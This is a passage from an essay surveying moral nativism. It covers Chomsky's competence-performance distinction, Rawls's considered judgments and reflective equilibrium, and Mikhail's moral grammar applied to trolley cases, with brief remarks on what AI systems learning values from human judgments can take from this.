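# Innate moral competence and what human moral judgments can teach a learner of values

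## Competence, performance and the claim of an innate moral faculty

Moral nativism is the view that some part of human moral psychology is innate and specific to morality. A trait is innate, roughly, if people develop it without having to learn it from experience. It is specific to morality if it is more than a by-product of some wider ability, such as memory or general intelligence. Nativists and their critics agree that children learn much of their morality from the people around them, but disagree about what, if anything, distinctly moral children bring to that learning.

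The most ambitious version of nativism is modeled on linguistics. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children can master a language only because they are born with a universal grammar, a set of principles that limit what a human language can be. Universal moral grammar is the hypothesis that humans have a comparable endowment for morality, from which each person's moral outlook grows. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls’s Linguistic Analogy*, defend the hypothesis and credit the comparison with language to the political philosopher John Rawls, who drew it in 1971. In their view, everyday moral judgments are imperfect evidence about an underlying moral faculty, because much else affects what people say. This matters to anyone who wants to learn people's values from such judgments, including the builders of AI systems that train on them, because a learner that copies every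 judgment will also copy the mistakes.

### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of her language, from performance, her use of it in actual situations. Recorded speech is full of false starts, broken rules and changes of plan mid-sentence, but no one concludes from this that the speakers don't know English. Both the linguist and the child learning the language have to work out the underlying system of rules from this imperfect record.

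One of Chomsky's examples, slightly shortened, is "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out is my friend". Most readers give up on this sentence, but it breaks no grammatical rule. "The man is my friend" is fine, and so is "the man who the boy pointed out is my friend", which adds a relative clause after "man". The difficult sentence adds another relative clause after "boy" by the same rule. It is hard to follow because readers must hold both the man and the boy in memory until their verbs arrive, though they can work out who recognized whom with pencil and paper. Chomsky therefore called the sentence grammatical but unacceptable. Grammaticality belongs to competence, while acceptability, which is roughly how natural a sentence is and how quickly it is understood, belongs to performance. A linguist who wrote a rule against such sentences because they baffle readers would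 be describing English grammar incorrectly.

Competence in this sense is mostly unconscious. Speakers cannot state the rules they follow, and Chomsky warned that their reports about their own knowledge may be mistaken. Hauser and colleagues draw an analogy to a baseball player who runs to the right spot to catch a fly ball. He may not know an equation for the ball's path, and knowing one would not help him catch it.

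In morality, competence is the system of principles a person uses to sort acts into the forbidden, the permissible and the obligatory. Performance is what the person says or does in a particular case, and it also reflects mood, attention, interests and the wording of the question. Suppose a woman hears a long story about a failed business, loses track of which partner knew of the debts, and blames the wrong one. When she sees a simple timeline, she reverses her verdict. Her principles may not have changed, and her first answer may have been an error of performance, like the reader's failure with the nested sentence.

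Emotion is harder to classify as competence or performance. In the strong version of their theory, Hauser and colleagues assign it to performance. They propose that an unconscious analysis of an act's causes and consequences produces the verdict, and that feelings come afterwards. On this view, switching off the brain's emotional circuits would impair moral behaviour but leave moral judgments normal. If emotion produces the verdict instead, the judgments should change too. In the weaker version, the analysis of the act always comes first but may lead to a verdict through emotion or reasoning. This version is much easier to accept, because any theory must explain how people grasp what happened before they react to it.

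The analogy has two weak points. First, there is no independent test. Chomsky admitted that linguists had no reliable procedure for measuring grammaticality, and that they would have to check any proposed test against speakers' intuitions. Linguists can accept this because they have many clear cases. Moral theorists have clear cases too, but they also care about cases on which people disagree, and there a theorist can protect almost any principle by dismissing conflicting judgments as performance errors. The dismissal is convincing only if the theorist can name the source of error beforehand and show that it affected the judgments. Rawls's restriction to "considered judgments", those that people make in favourable conditions, is one attempt to do so. Second, as Hauser and colleagues themselves point out, learning the rules of syntax does not change how anyone talks, even linguists, whereas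 a person who learns which moral principle she has been following may start to apply it deliberately or decide to drop it.

According to *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, moral psychologists who claim to study moral competence have sometimes overlooked the distinction between competence and performance in recent work. In the tradition of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, "moral competence" instead means skill in moral reasoning, which varies between people and shows in how they justify their answers. A person who judges consistently but cannot explain why could have full competence in Chomsky's sense and still do badly on a test of Kohlberg's kind.

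### Three questions taken from linguistics

Linguists in Chomsky's tradition ask what knowledge of language consists of, how people acquire it, and how they use it. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), the legal scholar John Mikhail adopts this programme to describe the nature and origin of moral knowledge, using concepts and models close to Chomsky's.

The descriptive question is what this knowledge consists of. People readily judge acts they have never come across, so they cannot be consulting a stored list of verdicts. Hauser and colleagues suppose that people apply abstract principles to the parts of an act: who did it, with what intention, to whom, and with what result. For example, people judge a mother who hits her three-year-old for no reason differently from a three-year-old who hits his mother for no reason, even though the two people and the blow are the same. Mikhail tries to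 specify these principles with detailed rules.

The linguistic model for how moral knowledge is acquired is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that learners end up knowing more than their experience could have taught them, so some of the knowledge must be innate. English-speaking children say "Frank's foolish" but, Hauser and colleagues report, never "Frank is more foolish than Joe's", although no one has taught them where the contraction is out of place. Hauser and colleagues leave open whether children's judgments about harm and fairness similarly go beyond what they have been taught.

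The question of how people use moral knowledge covers everything between that knowledge and their conduct, including emotion, deliberate reasoning and self-interest. Hauser and colleagues also ask how the moral faculty evolved and which parts of it other animals share.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A Parisian has unconscious, rule-governed knowledge of French, but she was not born with it. Similarly, evidence that people follow moral principles they cannot state is evidence of competence, but it does not show where the principles came from.

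### The Switch and Footbridge cases

Much of the evidence comes from two imaginary cases that grew out of work by the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. The wording varies between studies; Hauser and colleagues used the following versions.

In the Switch case, Denise is a passenger on a trolley whose brakes have failed and whose driver has fainted. Five people are on the track ahead, and the banks are too steep for them to get off in time. Denise can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person, or she can do nothing and let the five die.

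In the Footbridge case, Frank is on a bridge over the track and sees an out-of-control trolley heading for five people who cannot escape. Only a very heavy weight in its path would stop it, and the only one available is a large man with a backpack, who is also on the bridge. Frank can shove the man onto the track, which will kill him and save the five, or do nothing.

In both cases, one person dies if the agent acts and five die if not. Of about 5,000 people who answered on a website, most of them from English-speaking countries, 89% said it was permissible for Denise to turn the trolley and 11% said it was permissible for Frank to push the man. The principle of double effect produces this pattern, while "never kill" and "save as many as you can" do not. It holds that causing harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible where causing the same harm as a means is not. The death on the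 side track is a side effect because Denise's plan would work just as well if the track were empty, whereas Frank needs the man's body to stop the trolley.

But the two cases differ in other ways. Denise redirects an existing threat, while Frank creates a new one. Frank also has to use his hands, and the psychologist Joshua Greene attributes people's reluctance in cases like this to an emotional alarm at such personal violence. So even this large contrast does not by itself identify a principle of moral competence. Hauser and colleagues defend such artificial cases by arguing that people lack the settled opinions about runaway trolleys that they have about abortion, and that an experimenter can change one detail at a time.

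### Four positions on what is innate

The boldest position, here called *fixed principles*, is that the moral principles themselves are innate and the same in everyone. Mikhail comes closest to it among the writers discussed. *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* (Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, 2018), a survey of the field, describes the moral grammar of Mikhail and his allies as unconscious computations that apply innate principles to information about cause, intention and action, and yield intuitions that all people share.

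Hauser and colleagues allow for more variety. On their hypothesis, *principles with parameters*, the principles are universal, but some contain parameters, for which each culture chooses from a limited set of options, much as languages do on one version of Chomsky's theory. They observe that every culture generally forbids killing, but that cultures differ over the exceptions. Their example is the killing of an adulterous wife for the sake of honour, which they say custom expects her relatives to carry out in several Arab countries, and expected her husband to carry out in the American South of the past.

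A third group holds that people have *innate biases* in feeling or learning, and that cultures build the rules on top of them. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt is its best-known member. As Demaree-Cotton and Kahane explain his theory, moral intuitions are rapid emotional reactions produced by innate mechanisms dedicated to moral matters, and people mostly reason afterwards to defend what they already feel. Rex (2016), in a master's thesis on nativism, describes a related version of this view, in which evolved features of the mind make some norms more likely than others to arise and spread.

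On the remaining position, *general learning*, people acquire moral rules by means that serve many other purposes. Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate*, traces moral rules to emotions that people direct at themselves as well as at others. Someone who sees a friend cut her finger may feel disgust, but he feels no guilt or shame, so for Prinz he has no moral attitude to the event. On Prinz's account, a full moral attitude also extends to matters in which one has no part and includes anger at wrongdoers who feel no remorse. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who leans the same way, complains that her colleagues treat moral development as the product of nature and nurture alone and omit culture as a third source.

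The distinction between innate biases and general learning is less sharp than the labels suggest, since Prinz can grant that some emotions are innate. The two sides disagree about whether anything innate is specific to morality. Brain imaging has given the nativists little support. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane report that moral tasks engage many brain regions, and that the same regions also serve memory, imagination, causal reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Haidt and his co-author Craig Joseph reply that a specialised psychological mechanism need not occupy its own brain region. That is a fair reply, but it also means that this kind of imaging can hardly count in their favour. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe a field that has moved away from strong nativism and towards the study of moral learning.

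The positions lead one to expect different things of cultures, of children and of mistaken judgments.

| Position | Cultures | Children | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed principles (Mikhail) | Same verdict on the same act wherever people agree on the facts | Judgments that go beyond what adults taught or showed them | Lapses of memory, attention or impartiality; without them, people converge |
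| Principles with parameters (Hauser and colleagues) | Variation, but only within a limited range | Quick, untaught mastery of local norms; slower learning of foreign ones later | The same lapses; people from two cultures can disagree without either making one |
| Innate biases (Haidt) | Recurring themes, with rules that vary widely | Some rules come easily and others take effort | Feelings triggered by the wrong things, then defended by reasoning |
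| General learning (Prinz, Heyes) | Agreement where societies share problems or history | Judgments that follow what children saw, heard and felt | Departures from what the person or her community accepts; no species-wide standard |

Some of these expectations separate the positions better than others. Agreement across cultures is weak evidence for *fixed principles*, because *general learning* also predicts it wherever societies face the same difficulties. Judgments in children that no experience could have taught them would count heavily against *general learning*. A single society with a moral system outside the permitted range would in principle refute *principles with parameters*, since innate limits make learning easier only by ruling some moral systems out. But someone has to specify that range first, and Hauser and colleagues present the parameters as a question for research.

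### Universal, innate and correct

Three claims about a moral judgment are easy to confuse: that everyone makes it, that it has an innate basis, and that it is right.

A judgment can be universal without being innate. Suppose every society holds that borrowers must return what they borrow. Lending would soon stop wherever people thought otherwise, so each society could have learned the rule from experience. An innate principle can also lead to different judgments in different societies. If Hauser and colleagues are right about parameters, one such principle underlies customs of honour killing that most of the world condemns.

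An innate basis also does not make a judgment correct. Suppose humans have an inborn tendency to think worse of outsiders than of their own group. The fact that this tendency evolved would not make a resulting verdict against a stranger any more just.

Universal agreement can also be mistaken. If every society had once accepted slavery, slavery would still have been wrong, and the first person to object would have been right. Even a sceptic about moral facts can distinguish correct judgments from universally accepted ones, by taking "correct" to mean what people would accept if they were fully informed and had reflected.

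Where a judgment comes from bears on whether to trust it. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane point out that few people would rely on a verdict that came purely from the accused's race, or from fondness for him, and finding out what produces our verdicts is a job for psychology. But they add that we can't show that a process is reliable by its judgments unless we already know which judgments are right.

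## Rawls's considered judgments: which judgments count as evidence

If people can check moral judgments only against other moral judgments, they must decide which to trust first. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) proposed choosing judgments by who makes them and in what circumstances, regardless of the verdict. In a book twenty years later, he added the comparison with grammar that moral nativists have since taken up. The paper and the book differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests, in ways that affect what we can infer from a moral judgment.

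### The procedure of 1951

Rawls wanted to know whether there is a reasonable way to decide between competing interests. Suppose worshippers want their church bells rung at seven in the morning, when the night-shift nurses next door are going to bed and want quiet. Rawls asked who is fit to decide such a dispute before he asked who should prevail.

Rawls's "competent judge" needs normal intelligence, not expertise, along with ordinary knowledge of the world and a grasp of the facts of the case. She must also be reasonable, which for Rawls means following the evidence, looking for reasons on both sides, being willing to change her mind and knowing her own prejudices well enough to allow for them. Finally, she needs what he called sympathetic knowledge. For example, if church bells mean nothing to her, she has to imagine what they mean to worshippers, and she must consider each interest as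 carefully as if it were her own.

Rawls left the judge's opinions out of this description because he planned to defend certain principles partly on the ground that competent judges already apply them intuitively. That defence would be circular if judges counted as competent because they accepted those principles.

Even a competent judge sometimes judges badly, so Rawls added seven conditions on the judgment itself. A considered judgment is one that meets all seven.

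| Condition | A judgment about the bells that fails it |
|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for her verdict | A councillor backs the church because he fears for his seat |
| She does not stand to gain from it | One of the nurses decides the case |
| The conflict is real, and preferably familiar and not too hard | Students give their view of an imaginary church |
| She has looked into the facts and heard all sides | A judge rules before asking when the nurses sleep |
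| She feels certain | A judge leans towards the church but can't say she is sure |
| Competent judges decide similar cases the same way at other times and places | Judges in one town favour the church and those in the next favour the nurses |
| She has not derived the verdict from ethical principles | A utilitarian adds up the pleasure and the lost sleep |

Under the last condition, a judge may still study the case for weeks and rely on a common-sense rule, such as that people ought to keep their promises. But she may not derive her verdict from a theory, because the verdict would then be useless as a test of that theory.

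The third condition excludes answers to the Switch and Footbridge cases from considered judgments because both cases are imaginary. Rawls preferred problems that people knew and had had a chance to think about, whereas Hauser and colleagues favor runaway trolley cases because people have no settled opinions about them. The authority that Rawls claimed for considered judgments in 1951 therefore does not automatically extend to evidence from trolley cases.

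The next step in the *Outline* is to find an "explication" of the considered judgments. This is a set of principles such that any competent person who applied them consistently to the same cases would reach the same verdicts. The principles should be few, because a separate principle for every case would explain nothing. They must also be simple enough for an ordinary person to understand and use.

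Rawls called the search for an explication an empirical inquiry, but he denied that an explication is a theory of what causes people's judgments. It didn't matter to him whether the judges perceived moral facts or merely felt emotions that their upbringing had given them. So a set of principles could match every verdict about the bells without describing how the judges' minds work. Mikhail's moral grammar is supposed to describe how they work, so it needs evidence that an explication does not need.

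Matching the considered judgments is only the first of four tests that a principle has to pass. It must also win the free agreement of competent judges after open discussion, and it should help to settle disputes that trouble them, such as the dispute over punishment. The fourth test is whether the principle can prevail when it conflicts with some of the considered judgments, since the judges may decide that a judgment was mistaken.

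Rawls offered seven principles of justice that he hoped would pass his test. One of them allows a person's claim to be denied for the sake of another only if there is good evidence that the two claims conflict. The Inquisition defended its persecution of heretics by arguing that their teaching sent other people to hell. Since no ordinary evidence supported that belief, Rawls concluded that the persecution was unjust. But he wrote his principles without first collecting any judgments from competent judges. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, complains that the outcome was more doctrinaire than the method should have allowed. The complaint is fair if one takes the seven principles as results, but they are unobjectionable as hypotheses for others to test.

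### From inductive logic to grammar

In 1951 Rawls compared ethics with the study of inductive logic, which looks for sound rules for weighing evidence. Section 9 of his book *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999) introduces a comparison with language. Native speakers can tell well-formed sentences from malformed ones, and a linguist tries to state principles that draw the same distinctions. Rawls suggested that we may likewise think of moral theory as an attempt to describe our moral capacity, though he stressed that this view was provisional.

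The comparison allowed principles to be more complex. In 1951, Rawls required principles that an ordinary person could grasp. In section 9, he expected a correct account to go far beyond the standards people cite in everyday life, and he thought it might eventually need fairly sophisticated mathematics. That complexity makes sense if the principles describe unconscious knowledge.

He also relaxed the conditions on judgments. He now defined considered judgments as those in which our moral capacities are most likely to appear "without distortion". Rawls set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. He presumed that the person has the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge correctly. He dropped the ban on hypothetical cases and the requirement that other competent judges agree, so a calm and confident answer to the Switch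 case could now qualify.

In section 9, Rawls wrote that people acquire a sense of justice under normal social circumstances. He did not claim there that the moral capacity is innate, and he came closest to nativism when he remarked that the "more obvious learning principles" may not account for it. He assumed that people's principles are roughly the same or divide along a few traditional lines, but he did not claim that everyone shares the same principles, and he chose not to investigate further. For the purposes of the book, he wrote, only his own views and the reader's counted. The nativists who cite him added the claims about innateness and universality, so the evidence for those claims has to come from elsewhere.

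Even considered judgments can contain irregularities, so Rawls did not require a theory to fit them exactly. A person who sees an attractive account of her own sense of justice may revise some of her judgments. She reaches what Rawls called reflective equilibrium when she has weighed the proposed accounts and has either revised her judgments to fit one of them or kept her original convictions. The best account of her sense of justice is the one that fits her judgments at that point.

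How much her judgments change depends on which accounts she considers. In narrow reflective equilibrium, she considers only accounts that already match her judgments apart from minor discrepancies. In wide reflective equilibrium, she considers every account she might plausibly accept, together with the philosophical arguments for each, and her sense of justice may change radically. Rawls said moral philosophy is concerned with the wide kind. He doubted that anyone could reach it, because nobody can examine every possible theory, and he left open whether two people who started from different judgments would end up with the same ones.

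### A worked case

The *Outline* gives an example of a principle that conflicts with a judgment. The principle is that nobody deserves moral condemnation for a trait he would have had no matter what he chose. But Rawls observed that competent people often condemn others for such traits.

Suppose Ruth accepts the principle but despises her brother-in-law Tom for his timidity. He freezes in arguments and has never stood up for his children at school. She then learns that Tom has been timid since infancy and that years of effort have not changed him. She can't keep both the principle and her judgment unless she revises something else.

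She might withdraw the judgment, as Rawls said people often do when someone points out the conflict. It would help if she could also see what had misled her. Perhaps she had assumed that Tom never tried, or she was angry with him about money.

Or she might amend the principle. She thinks of a man who has always enjoyed frightening children and cannot help it, and she still considers him a bad person. She concludes that an unchosen trait can make someone a worse person, but that nobody may reproach them for it. She can then go on thinking less of Tom, as long as she stops treating him as if he were at fault.

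Or she might question whether Tom's timidity was beyond his control. If she discovers that a treatment he refused works for most people like him, the conflict disappears, and she can keep both the principle and the judgment. According to the encyclopedia entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, she need not favour any one type of belief and should revise whatever seems least likely to be true after thorough reflection.

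So far Ruth has only adjusted views she already held, and if she stops here she may reach narrow equilibrium. To approach wide equilibrium, she would have to consider theories that start from different assumptions. A utilitarian might tell her that blame is a tool for changing behaviour, so blaming Tom is wrong only because it doesn't work. Another philosopher might argue that nobody ultimately chooses his own character. If that argument convinces her, she may give up condemning people altogether, a much larger change than Tom's case seemed to call for.

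Suppose she withdraws her judgment. Her principle may have governed her moral thinking all along, and irritation with Tom may have caused a lapse. In that case her second verdict is better evidence of her competence than her first. But she may also have adopted the principle recently because it sounded fair, in which case her competence has changed and the first verdict accurately expressed the old one. The revision looks the same either way, and the same problem arises in experiments where researchers ask people to reconsider their answers.

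Rawls thought it desirable, but not essential, to find a cause for the rejected judgment, such as a factual mistake or a narrow bias. Someone who only wants to decide what to believe about Tom can perhaps do without one, but a psychologist describing Ruth's moral competence needs independent evidence that the judgment was a lapse.

### Description and justification

Rawls's method has been read both as a description of a human capacity and as a way to justify moral principles. The two readings are compatible as long as equilibrium is narrow. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, a philosophical defence of the method, compares the principles of narrow equilibrium to a grammar that describes a person's syntactic competency. The comparison fits wide equilibrium badly, because if philosophical arguments persuade Ruth to give up blame, the resulting theory describes what she now thinks and may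 be a poor guide to the moral sense she had before.

Rawls saw part of this difficulty. In the 1971 edition of his book, he called moral philosophy "Socratic" because people may want to change their considered judgments once they see the principles behind them, even when the principles fit perfectly. (He dropped this passage from the revised edition.) By contrast, a linguist whose grammar fits a speaker's competence perfectly has succeeded in describing it, whether or not the speaker likes the rules.

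In *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, Mikhail (2011) argues that many disputes about Rawls arise because commentators treat his several accounts of the method as one. He mainly criticizes the philosopher Norman Daniels, whose interpretation of wide equilibrium many scholars take as authoritative. For Daniels, a person reaches wide equilibrium when her considered judgments, principles and background theories fit together. Mikhail calls this account deliberately non-psychological and contrasts it with Rawls's own, which was partly psychological. The difference matters for moral nativism because beliefs can be coherent in Daniels's sense without showing anything about how the mind produces moral judgments.

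Rawls moved away from the descriptive reading. In lectures published in 1980, he defended his principles as ones that people who think of themselves as free and equal could agree on. According to *Rawls' New Methodology* (1990), a comment in a law journal, his earlier work had seemed to offer an Archimedean point, a standpoint from which one could assess any society. In a 1985 essay subtitled "Political Not Metaphysical", he presented his theory as a basis for agreement among citizens of a constitutional democracy. Such an agreement does not depend on an innate moral faculty. Mikhail and Hauser took up a project that Rawls had sketched in a few pages and then dropped.

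### Hare and Singer: does the method only systematise opinion?

R. M. Hare and Peter Singer, both utilitarians, attacked the method soon after the book appeared. They argued that a theory that succeeds by matching our existing views can describe those views but can't show whether they are right. This charge of subjectivism was easy to make because Rawls had said that only the author's and the reader's views counted.

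In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* (1976), O'Neil responds to the charge that Rawls relied on his private intuitions. He argues that Rawls relies only on judgments that competent judges share. In ethics as in science, he says, objectivity requires a rational procedure for justifying principles, and any such procedure must appeal to a consensus at some point. This is a good reply to the charge, but it does less to show that the shared judgments are true. Rawls's 1951 conditions admit a judgment only if competent judges agree on it, so the selection itself guarantees much of the consensus. Agreement among considered judgments in this sense cannot show that moral principles are universal, because Rawls had already removed the cases on which judges disagree.

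Mikhail replies that Hare underestimated both halves of Rawls's project. Describing common moral judgments accurately has been a central problem throughout the history of moral philosophy, so Rawls cannot be faulted for working on it. Rawls also had an argument for his principles besides their fit with our judgments. He asked which principles people would choose in an "original position", where a "veil of ignorance" hides their identities, talents and social circumstances from them. If people would choose a principle under these conditions, that is meant to be a reason to accept it.

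Mikhail is right that Rawls did not infer that his principles were correct simply from their fit with our considered judgments. But Mikhail's defence does not remove Hare's worry. As Mikhail explains, Rawls justified the original position partly by adjusting its description until the principles chosen there agreed with those judgments. If the judgments are all mistaken in the same direction, the adjustment can carry the mistake into the original position. The argument from the original position is therefore less independent of the argument from fit than it looks.

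Singer distrusted our particular moral judgments for a more specific reason. He suggested we assume that they probably come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, or customs that once helped a group to survive, in which case it would be best to forget them. Rawls had hoped in 1951 that individual biases would cancel out once an explication covered many people's judgments. Averaging removes errors that point in different directions, but not a prejudice that everyone shares. The looser conditions of section 9 can also fail to exclude such a prejudice, because people can be calm and have no stake in the outcome when they condemn someone for marrying outside his caste.

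McMahan (2013), in *Moral Intuition*, replies that we have nothing better to replace our judgments with. We let physics overrule common sense because physical theories predict events and give us control over nature. No moral theory has comparable credentials, and philosophers do not even agree about what would justify one. McMahan's example comes from Hare, who argued that we should do to others what we are glad that others did to us. Hare himself said this principle implies that abortion and remaining childless are both generally wrong. Most readers who find this conclusion absurd will ask directly whether it matters that a child who was never conceived would have been glad to exist, rather than go back to check the foundations of Hare's theory.

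This reply is a reason not to discard all particular judgments at once, but, as McMahan admits, the weakness of moral theories is not evidence that our intuitions are reliable. Singer's argument is most useful when someone applies it case by case, using evidence about where a judgment came from rather than relying on general suspicion. For example, if a historian shows that a rule about caste arose to protect one group's property, a person seeking wide equilibrium should count that against the rule.

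### Nagel: English and wrongness

Thomas Nagel, reviewing the book in 1973, objected to the comparison with language. He argued that whatever native speakers agree on is English, but what ordinary people agree in condemning is not necessarily wrong.

Mikhail answers that Nagel overlooked the distinction between competence and performance. Linguists do not treat whatever speakers agree on as English, as Chomsky's sentence about the man, the boy and the students shows. They need a theory to decide which of speakers' reactions reflect competence. Rawls likewise never proposed to accept every common condemnation as correct.

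So Nagel's remark, taken literally, is wrong about linguistics, as Mikhail says. But Nagel can restate his objection in terms of competence. Once a linguist knows the competence that English speakers share, there is no further question of whether their grammar is the correct one for English, whereas we could know the moral competence that everyone shares and still ask whether its verdicts are right. If that competence included an inborn bias against outsiders, people could apply it without error and still judge strangers unjustly. Mikhail's answer therefore defends the comparison with linguistics as a way to study moral psychology, but it does not show that the principles of our moral competence are true.

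### Moral views inside the filter

Rawls guarded against one kind of circularity by excluding judgments that people derive from the principles under test. Another kind may remain. If his conditions for counting a judgment as evidence already contain moral views, the judgments that meet them will tend to support those views.

In the *Outline*, Rawls defended his choice of characteristics by saying that they all help people to come to know things. He contrasted them with ideologies, which reserve knowledge of justice for a particular race or class. The defence works well for intelligence, factual knowledge and openness to evidence, which a chemist needs as much as a judge. It is weaker for sympathetic knowledge, because Rawls justified that requirement by saying that the habits it involves are believed to be necessary for fair decisions on moral issues, and fairness is a moral idea. Someone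 who thinks that a mother should put her own child first might object that the requirement treats partiality only as an obstacle to justice. Rawls could reply that a judge can consider every interest with equal care and still conclude that mothers may favour their children. But his requirement still excludes a mother's own judgment when her child's interests are at stake.

Some philosophers would not limit the evidence to considered judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a permissive view that intuitions and philosophical theories are simply opinions, which the philosopher's task is to bring into equilibrium. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* likewise argues that there is no need to select considered judgments in advance. If Ruth condemns Tom in anger, she can include that judgment with all the others, and she will probably give it up when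 she compares it with the rest of her beliefs.

This removes a possible source of circularity from the justification of principles, but it gives more influence to whatever opinions a person starts with. It is less useful for describing moral competence, because the filter was meant to separate competence from lapses of performance. Anyone who wants an AI system to learn from idealised judgments also has to choose which conditions those judgments must meet.

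Experiments can help with part of that choice. If people contradict their rested verdicts when they are tired, that is a reason to prefer the rested ones. But other conditions depend on what one counts as a distortion. Martin (2012) argues in *Against the Linguistic Analogy* that Mikhail's model cannot account for broad patterns in people's judgments, including partiality towards the young, relatives and members of their own group. A defender of the model could classify this partiality as a performance error and set those judgments aside. But he would be begging the question unless he had evidence that people's underlying principles are impartial, and he could not get that evidence from a sample that excluded partial judgments from the start.

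## The proposed moral grammar: from a described act to a verdict

To tell whether a partial judgment is a lapse, we must first say which principles the person has. Mikhail has tried to state those principles in more detail than anyone else. His model takes a short description of an act and derives a verdict from it in explicit steps. *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998) sketched an early version on a single page, and *Moral Grammar and Intuitive Jurisprudence* (Mikhail, 2011) developed it into a formal model.

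The brain need not carry out the steps in the order Mikhail lists them. *Universal moral grammar* follows the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the question of what a system computes from how it does so and in what hardware. A calculator and a child with a pencil can both compute 17 + 25 using different methods. Mikhail asks what people compute when they judge an act, so the main test of his model is whether it gives the same verdicts they do.

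### Acts as trees

The model uses an idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who studied how people do one thing by doing another. For example, a courier rings a doorbell by pressing a button. He brings the resident to the door by ringing the bell, and he also wakes a baby.

An act tree arranges these descriptions of what the courier did. Its trunk runs from the movement of his finger to his goal and contains everything he does to reach that goal. Waking the baby goes on a side branch, because it results from ringing the bell but does nothing to get the parcel delivered. Mikhail and his co-authors argue that a judgment of permissibility depends on such a tree and not on the story's wording.

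The grammar assigns tree diagrams only to acts and omissions. *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law* points out that an apple tree that drops its fruit into a hungry person's hands has not done anything virtuous. Most acts, such as putting a pen on a desk, are also of no moral interest.

### From the story to the tree

Readers of the stories about Denise and Frank have to supply the ideas of battery, consent, and the difference between a means and a side effect, because none of these is in the text. Mikhail calls the rules for doing this conversion rules.

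The reader first puts the events in the order they happened. Denise throws the switch, the trolley turns, it reaches the man on the side track, and he dies. Frank shoves the man, who lands on the track, and the trolley hits him and stops short of the five.

Next, the reader fills in the causes. To kill someone is to cause his death, and a trolley causes death by striking people. So the reader inserts a collision between the trolley's turn and the man's death, even if he has read only that the trolley will kill the man. Frank's case has two contacts, the shove and the collision.

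Two rules then identify the good and bad effects: the death of a person is bad, and preventing something bad is good. Each story therefore has one bad effect, the death of one man, and one good effect, the survival of five people.

The reader must also work out what each agent intends. Mikhail supposes that people assume an agent is pursuing the good effect and would rather avoid the bad one, unless they have evidence to the contrary. The reader then works backwards from that goal. Frank can save the five only by having the trolley hit the man, so he intends the collision as a means. Denise needs the trolley to leave the main track, but what it hits afterwards doesn't help save the five, so she foresees the collision without intending it.

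Finally, the reader assumes that nobody consents to being hit by a trolley unless the story says so. This turns the collision into a battery, the legal term for harmful contact of this kind. Mikhail (2013), in *Any Animal Whatever*, takes his definition from an American summary of the law of torts, which are wrongs for which the victim can sue:

Harmful battery = act + intention to make harmful or offensive contact + harmful contact + no consent + no privilege

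Mikhail treats the first three elements as enough to make an act wrong unless the agent has a defence of consent or privilege. "Privilege" covers justifications such as self-defence. He suggests that some other animals may be able to recognize the first three elements, but that only humans may be able to handle the defences.

An experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe raises an objection to the step about intention. In it, a company chairman approves a profitable scheme without caring how it will affect the environment. When the scheme damaged the environment, most people said he harmed it intentionally, but when the scheme benefited the environment, few said he helped it intentionally. If disapproval affects what people count as intentional, they do not always settle the intention before they reach a moral verdict. Mikhail can reply that his model relies on the difference between a means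 and a side effect, not on how people use the word "intentionally". But he still needs to show that people draw that distinction without relying on their moral views.

### From the tree to the verdict

In Mikhail's account, deontic rules turn a tree into a verdict. These are rules about what is forbidden, permissible or obligatory. One prohibits battery and another prohibits homicide. Both cover harm the agent causes knowingly as well as harm she causes on purpose, so Denise and Frank both break them and both need a justification.

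The principle of double effect can supply one. In Mikhail's version, an otherwise forbidden act is permissible if it meets four conditions:

- The agent does not intend the forbidden act itself, either as a goal or as a means.
- She intends the good effects and not the bad ones.
- The good effects outweigh the bad ones.
- She has no morally better alternative.

To compare good and bad effects, Mikhail uses a method that the American jurist Henry Terry devised for deciding whether a risk is reasonable. Its factors are how likely the harm is, how valuable the thing at risk is, how valuable the agent's aim is, how likely the act is to achieve that aim, and how likely the aim is to fail without the act. In the trolley stories every outcome is certain, so the comparison is five lives against one. Denise would have a weaker case if the brakes might recover on their own, because the five might then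 survive without her act.

Denise meets all four conditions, so she may turn the trolley. Frank may not push the man, because he fails the first condition. The battery is on the trunk of his act tree, as a means to his end.

An act is obligatory if it is forbidden not to do it, so Mikhail needs a rule about omissions to get the verdict "obligatory". He adds a rule of rescue, which forbids letting someone die when the agent could easily prevent it without endangering herself or breaking a more basic rule. If the side track were empty, Denise would have to turn the trolley. With a man on the track, turning it means knowingly killing him, so the rule of rescue no longer requires it, and she may turn the trolley or leave it alone.

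Mikhail's use of battery also helps with the old "problem of closeness", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists among the criticisms of the principle. Frank does not need the man to die, since his plan would also succeed if the man survived the collision and the trolley stopped. He could therefore claim that he intends only to block the trolley and merely foresees the death. Mikhail's tree for Frank does place the homicide on a side branch, but not the battery. Frank might answer that he intends the contact but not the harm. But intending offensive contact is enough for battery, and shoving a stranger off a bridge is offensive contact.

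### The loop track

The Denise and Frank cases differ in too many ways to show that double effect explains people's judgments. Two further cases, with agents called Ned and Oscar, remove most of these differences.

Ned can turn a trolley onto a side track that loops back to the main track just before the five. A heavy man is standing on the loop. If Ned turns the trolley, it would kill the man, but his body would stop it. If the man were not there, the trolley would go round the loop and kill the five anyway. Oscar faces the same choice, except that a heavy object on the loop would stop the trolley, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object.

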